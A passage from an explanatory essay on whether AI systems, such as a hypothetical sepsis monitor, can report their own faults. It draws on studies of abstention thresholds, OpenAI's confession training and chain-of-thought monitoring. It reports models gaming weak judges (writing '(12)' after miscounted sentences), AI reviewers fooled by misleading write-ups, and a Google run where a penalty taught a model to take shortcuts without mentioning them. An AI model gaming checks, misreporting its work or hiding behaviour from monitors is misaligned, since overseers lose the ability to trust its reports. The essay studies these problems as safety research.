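*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

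| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is easier for a hospital with a single sepsis program. Its staff might judge that a wrong score does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with leaving the patient to the nurses. The penalty would then be 19 points and the threshold 95%. If the developer instead graded the program only on the share of patients it got right, the program would score best by never abstaining.

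### Telling a model the threshold

This scheme works only if models follow the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether they do, using 12 versions of small open language models and 1,000 short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, all 12 did worse than a model that never answered, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the scale above.

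The wording of the instructions affected abstention much more than the threshold did. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. For one version, this inconsistency affected 40% of the questions.

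Poor self-knowledge could explain some of this, so Moon also showed each model its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, and the model had to decide whether to give the answer. If the stated probability was 80%, the model should have given the answer at a threshold of 50% and withheld it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04, so they barely used the threshold even when they did not have to judge their own accuracy.

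Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon describes a 2026 study in which Kalai and colleagues gave stated thresholds to four of the most capable models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by never answering.

A designer can have an ordinary program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon tried this by using questions with known answers to convert the models' P(True) estimates into realistic probabilities. With this method, a stricter threshold can't produce more answers. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at the 50% threshold, but when Moon applied a conversion based on one collection of questions to another, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%. The conversion may therefore fail when the cases change, which is also when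 a monitor is likely to lose competence.

These results also make a monitor's abstention count harder to interpret. If adding one line to the instructions can raise the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, a hospital that rewrites its monitor's instructions could mistake the resulting increase for a loss of competence. It would have to measure a new baseline after every change in wording.

### Questions with missing information

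Researchers can also lower a system's competence on purpose and check whether it reports the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this by withholding information, as part of a larger test of 20 language models. The test used more than 35,000 questions that had no good answer because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, or an essential detail is missing. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by taking solvable problems and deleting everything before the final question.

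Models nearly always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so, so an abstention on these questions was more trustworthy than a confident answer.

Training models to reason through problems in writing made abstention worse. Two models with this training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

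The scoring argument offers a likely explanation. Reasoning training typically uses problems with known answers and rewards the model for reaching them, so abstaining never earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive training stages of one open model and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the percentages don't describe current systems. But the incentive to answer rather than abstain remains wherever developers reward only correct answers.

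A carefully written instruction increased abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, developers may only need to train them to report information they already have.

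Testers could apply the same method to other kinds of damage. On the invented ward, they could withhold a patient's blood pressure, make the laboratory database return an error message, or bury the latest readings under months of old notes. They could also replace the model with a compressed version, which needs less memory but may be less accurate. For each kind of damage, they would measure how far accuracy falls and how often the program reports a problem. They would also need to run the program undamaged to count false reports. The error message deserves particular attention because Wu's AI assistant turned one into a confident news report.

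### Reports after the answer

OpenAI has tried a different kind of self-report, which it calls a *confession*. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to produce one:

1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A further message asks it for a report on that answer.
3. The report lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties.
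4. A separate AI model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer itself.

If the model cheated on a task and reports the cheating, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets more for the honest report. Ordinary training gives a model no such reason to expose a bad answer.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, such as inventing facts or gaming a test. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to report it 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have left about 9% of the violations unreported. If a fifth did, it would have left 22% unreported.

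A model might also learn to deceive the judge that scores its reports. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false report about the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest report can point to the trick, which is easy to check, so the judge may accept that report much more than half the time.

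An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. OpenAI asked a model for letters whose sentences had to contain an exact number of words, and used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's reports on its own failures, yet the reports became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

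This format could suit a monitor. A sepsis program could end each round by listing what it should have done, such as reading fresh data for every bed, and marking what it had not completed. But the report would cover only the goals on its list. Barak and colleagues note that a model's confessions might be honest on the questions people ask but not on "questions we did not know to ask for". For example, nobody would have thought to list heart patients before anyone realized they were a problem.

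### Whether a faulty system can judge itself

The fault that makes an answer wrong may also make the system's confidence estimate wrong, much as a shared data source caused the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* to fail. A program that has learned to associate sepsis with a racing pulse will give a low score to a heart patient whose pulse does not race, and for the same reason it may assign very high confidence to that score.

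Suppose the program flags 80% of its own errors as doubtful. It scores 5% of ordinary patients wrongly, so 1% of them receive a wrong score without a flag. It scores 40% of heart patients wrongly, so if it still flagged 80% of those errors, 8% of heart patients would receive a wrong score without a flag. If the fault also reduced its flagging to 20% of errors, that share would rise to 32%.

Judging work can be easier than doing it. Counting the words in a finished sentence is easier than writing a good one with exactly 12. Similarly, a program can detect that a blood pressure reading is missing without being good at diagnosing sepsis.

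The results suggest that each argument holds for a different kind of fault. Self-reports work best when the system has clear evidence of its failure. In OpenAI's experiments, the model could look back at what it had written and find the trick it had used. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognized its mistake. Degraded competence consists largely of unrecognized mistakes, so OpenAI's 4.4% figure probably makes self-reports look more reliable than they would be on the ward.

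Missing information is a more hopeful case because the evidence of it is in the system's input. In AbstentionBench, some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but answered anyway. Training could build on that doubt, provided it stops rewarding guesses.

A separate AI reviewer would not share all of the monitor's faults, but it can repeat the monitor's errors if it relies on the monitor's explanation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience asking AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. The reviewers did reasonably well on straightforward cases, but some write-ups convinced them that a system had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when they were told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These observations are informal, but they suggest that a reviewer should check a patient's readings as well as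 the monitor's explanation of its score.

How much operators should trust a self-report depends on how often the system reports real faults and how often it reports false ones. Suppose the sepsis program has a 5% chance of having lost competence, and a healthy program wrongly reports a loss 2% of the time.

| Share of real losses the program reports | Chance of a real loss after a report | Chance of a real loss if there is no report |
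|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 1.6% |
| 10%, because the fault also harms self-assessment | 21% | 4.6% |

In the second case, the program is still four times as likely to have lost competence after a report, which justifies checking patients by hand. Without a report, the chance falls only from 5% to 4.6%, so silence gives almost no reassurance. In Meyer's terms, nurses should comply with the program's self-reports but not rely on its silence, unless tests have shown that it reports the kind of fault in question.

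A hospital could improve the program's self-assessment by giving it outside evidence, such as its recent results on tests with known answers. If it missed 5 of its last 12 test cases with a slowed pulse, that would justify lower confidence in its scores for similar patients. Simple software could report the test results just as well, but an AI system might be better at recognizing which new patients resemble the ones it missed.

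### A penalty that produced false calm

Developers also look for faults in the reasoning that many AI models write out before answering. Here the written reasoning serves as the monitor, and the developers are the operators. They look mainly for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

In October 2026, Google described a training run that made this reasoning less informative. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, the training accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course:

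- language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who searched the model's reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had probably grown. The model could improve its score by no longer mentioning shortcuts while still taking them and collecting the reward. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This evidence comes from one small run, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in a large one.

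Google cited the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same danger applies to a monitor's fault announcements. Suppose nurses complain that they get too many messages saying a sepsis score is unreliable, and the supplier retrains the program to send fewer. The program could do this either by becoming more reliable or by withholding warnings about unreliable scores. The supplier should therefore reward correct announcements in cases where the supplier knows whether there was a fault, and measure the program's accuracy separately. OpenAI's confession training also avoids the problem, because an honest report never reduces the reward for the answer.

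Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's researchers are therefore working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly. Confessions may also help, since OpenAI found they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

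### How far the training carries over

Developers can't train a monitor on every fault it will meet, so its self-reporting has to work for new faults too. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is similarly meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Moon found the same problem with abstention. He trained one of the small models to answer or abstain at two stated thresholds, but it did not consistently follow other thresholds. Adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but still failed a test Moon had set in advance.

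Later training can also weaken the effects of earlier training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before its final stages of training. The documents about badly behaved systems made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the two kinds of document produced similar results. A supplier that updates its monitor would therefore need to check that the monitor still reports its own faults.

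Other results are more encouraging. When OpenAI tested its confessions on kinds of tasks that differed from those in training, most were still accurate. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that teaching a model the principles behind good behavior can work better than showing it examples alone. Training on cases similar to a test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas carried over to very different situations.

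These experiments concerned a model's conduct, and recognizing a lost skill may be harder to teach, but they still suggest how to train and test a self-reporting monitor. The supplier could use many kinds of data problems to teach the sepsis program why missing or unfamiliar data make a score unreliable, and keep other kinds for the final test. If the program had practiced only on missing blood pressures and broken laboratory links, the test could use heart patients with a slowed pulse. If the program failed to report its errors on those patients, nurses could still use its reports of missing data, but the hospital would need planted cases to find out when the program had become worse at recognizing sepsis.
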